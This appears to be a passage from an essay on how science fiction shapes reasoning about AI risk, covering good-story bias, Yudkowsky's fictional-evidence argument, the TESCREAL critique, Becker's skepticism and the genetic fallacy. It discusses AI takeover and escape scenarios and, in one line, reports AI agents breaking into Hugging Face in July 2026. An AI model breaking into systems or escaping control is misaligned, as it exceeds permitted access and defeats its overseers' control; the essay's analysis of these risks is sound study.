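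Bostrom's advice, applied to machines, can make some dangers seem less likely and others more likely. A chase between the stars makes a good story, so we should be suspicious if it seems likely. A superintelligence that kills everybody in an afternoon makes a very poor story, because the heroes have nothing to do. Hanson's colonists, who slowly give up everything they value in order to launch more probes, would make an even worse one. Someone who takes Bostrom's advice might therefore end up less worried about berserkers and more worried about AI.

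According to LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky first used that phrase in a 2003 talk. He developed the point in a 2007 essay, available online as Read the Sequences' *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He reported that when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time.

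Yudkowsky argues that stories mislead even after readers correct for drama, because a story can't express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a scene in which a man boards an alien ship carrying a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent, and a black discus with 45 percent. Real forecasts assign probabilities like this, but nobody could enjoy a novel that did. A novelist has to choose one weapon, one ship and one ending. Readers then remember all these choices under a short name, as if they were a single idea.

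Yudkowsky measured the evidence a detailed scenario needs in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. A scenario as detailed as *The Matrix* might need 100 bits to reach even odds, so its odds before any evidence would be about one in $2^{100}$, or one in $10^{30}$. After 98 bits its odds would still be only one to four, but five more bits would raise them to eight to one. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the scenario worth considering, and people who start by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" are considering it without that evidence. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but the same reasoning applies to an escaped AI, where each detail about its ship, its factory and its plans needs its own support.

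He also observed that people treat the *Terminator* films as a historical case, as though the nuclear war in them had happened on another planet. Viewers don't exactly believe the films, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, the date of the war. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction the same way. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody pointed out that a character in a Vinge novel had such equipment and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending a fictional person's abilities.

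People who know about this error can still make it. Yudkowsky has often used fiction to explain his views, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a long story about an AI takeover. At least one reader has complained that he generalizes from fictional evidence in his fictional dialogues, because he decides which objections fail. A story can legitimately show what a claim means, but the reader still needs a reason from outside the story to think that events would go that way.

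### Critics of the field's origins

Other critics see a problem beyond a few misleading films. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, traces the race to build artificial general intelligence to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that many of their members hope enhanced or digital people will spread through space. In their view, people who promise utopia and people who warn of extinction belong to the same tradition, and both distract attention from the harm that AI companies already do.

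The history of the probe supports part of this account, since transhumanists did bring Freitas's design into writing on existential risk. But the account fits Wiener and Good badly. Before most of these movements existed, both had argued that machines might get out of control, and Wiener did not promise a utopia.

Defenders of the movements have objected to the label. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024), Ozy Brennan complained that it lumps together people who disagree about a great deal, including some who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and others who want to ban it. Gebru and Torres can fairly reply that movements with a shared ancestry often disagree. But if the same ancestry produced both conclusions, we can't use it to decide which one is right.

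Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on the ancestry of the ideas, that engineers can test a system with a defined task but nobody can say what it would mean to test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want researchers to build systems for specific purposes. Someone who fears a rogue AI could accept this advice too, since Wiener worried that people would start machines whose purposes they hadn't properly specified.

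The science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, focuses more on science fiction. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he argues that technology billionaires have taken their plans for space colonies and superintelligent machines from stories, and treat them as the inevitable future. He is skeptical of both the fear of superintelligence and the hope for it. He also objects to the plans themselves, arguing that space is a terrible place to live and that growth can't continue forever.

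A rough calculation shows how strong the second point is. The Sun gives off about $2 \times 10^{13}$ times as much energy as humanity uses. If our energy use grew by 2 percent a year, we would need the Sun's entire output in about 1,550 years, and growth would have to slow soon afterwards. This limit is a serious objection to promises of endless growth, but it offers much less protection from a runaway machine, which could do all the damage people fear long before reaching it.

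Becker's doubts about space also apply more easily to people than to probes, because a machine doesn't need air and can wait 1,000 years for a factory to grow. The corresponding objection to a probe is that nobody knows how to achieve closure in a light payload. That objection counts strongly against interstellar escape but doesn't apply to digital escape. People who dismiss digital escape as science fiction have had to explain away an actual event since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

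Some caution about the storytellers is still reasonable. *The Next Evolution* warns that the early works may have a dystopian bias, and notes that young white men wrote the vast majority of them. A different group of writers might have imagined other relationships between people and machines, with fewer wars. This is a reason to look for neglected possibilities, but it doesn't show that any particular danger already identified is imaginary.

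### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Someone who dismissed atomic bombs because the idea appeared in a novel, for example, would have been badly wrong. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, which describes atomic bombs, in 1932. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later tried to keep his patent secret because Wells had shown him what it might lead to.

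People also commit the fallacy in reverse when they trust an idea because of its supposed origin, which the name "von Neumann probe" may encourage.

A belief's origin matters when the belief has no other support. If someone expects robots to rebel only because they rebel in films, pointing to the films removes the reason for the belief, though it doesn't show that robots will be obedient. Szilard, by contrast, could explain how a chain reaction would work and propose experiments to look for one. It is therefore useful to ask which premises of the argument about AI escape have that kind of support.

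An origin in fiction can also explain why one danger gets more attention than another. Suppose there are ten equally likely disasters, and two of them make good films. If researchers put 80 percent of their effort into those two, each gets 40 percent, while each of the other eight gets 2.5 percent. Each of the two would then have sixteen times as many papers as any of the others. Someone who judged the dangers by the number of papers would be badly misled, even if every paper were sound.

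This is probably the most defensible version of the critics' complaint, but interstellar escape isn't an obvious example of it. Few writers have set out the escape argument in full, so it may have received too little scrutiny rather than too much. A war between people and armed robots fits the complaint much better. Filmmakers keep returning to it, while Bostrom, in a note to the paper that introduced good-story bias, called the chance that humanity would die that way "extremely small".
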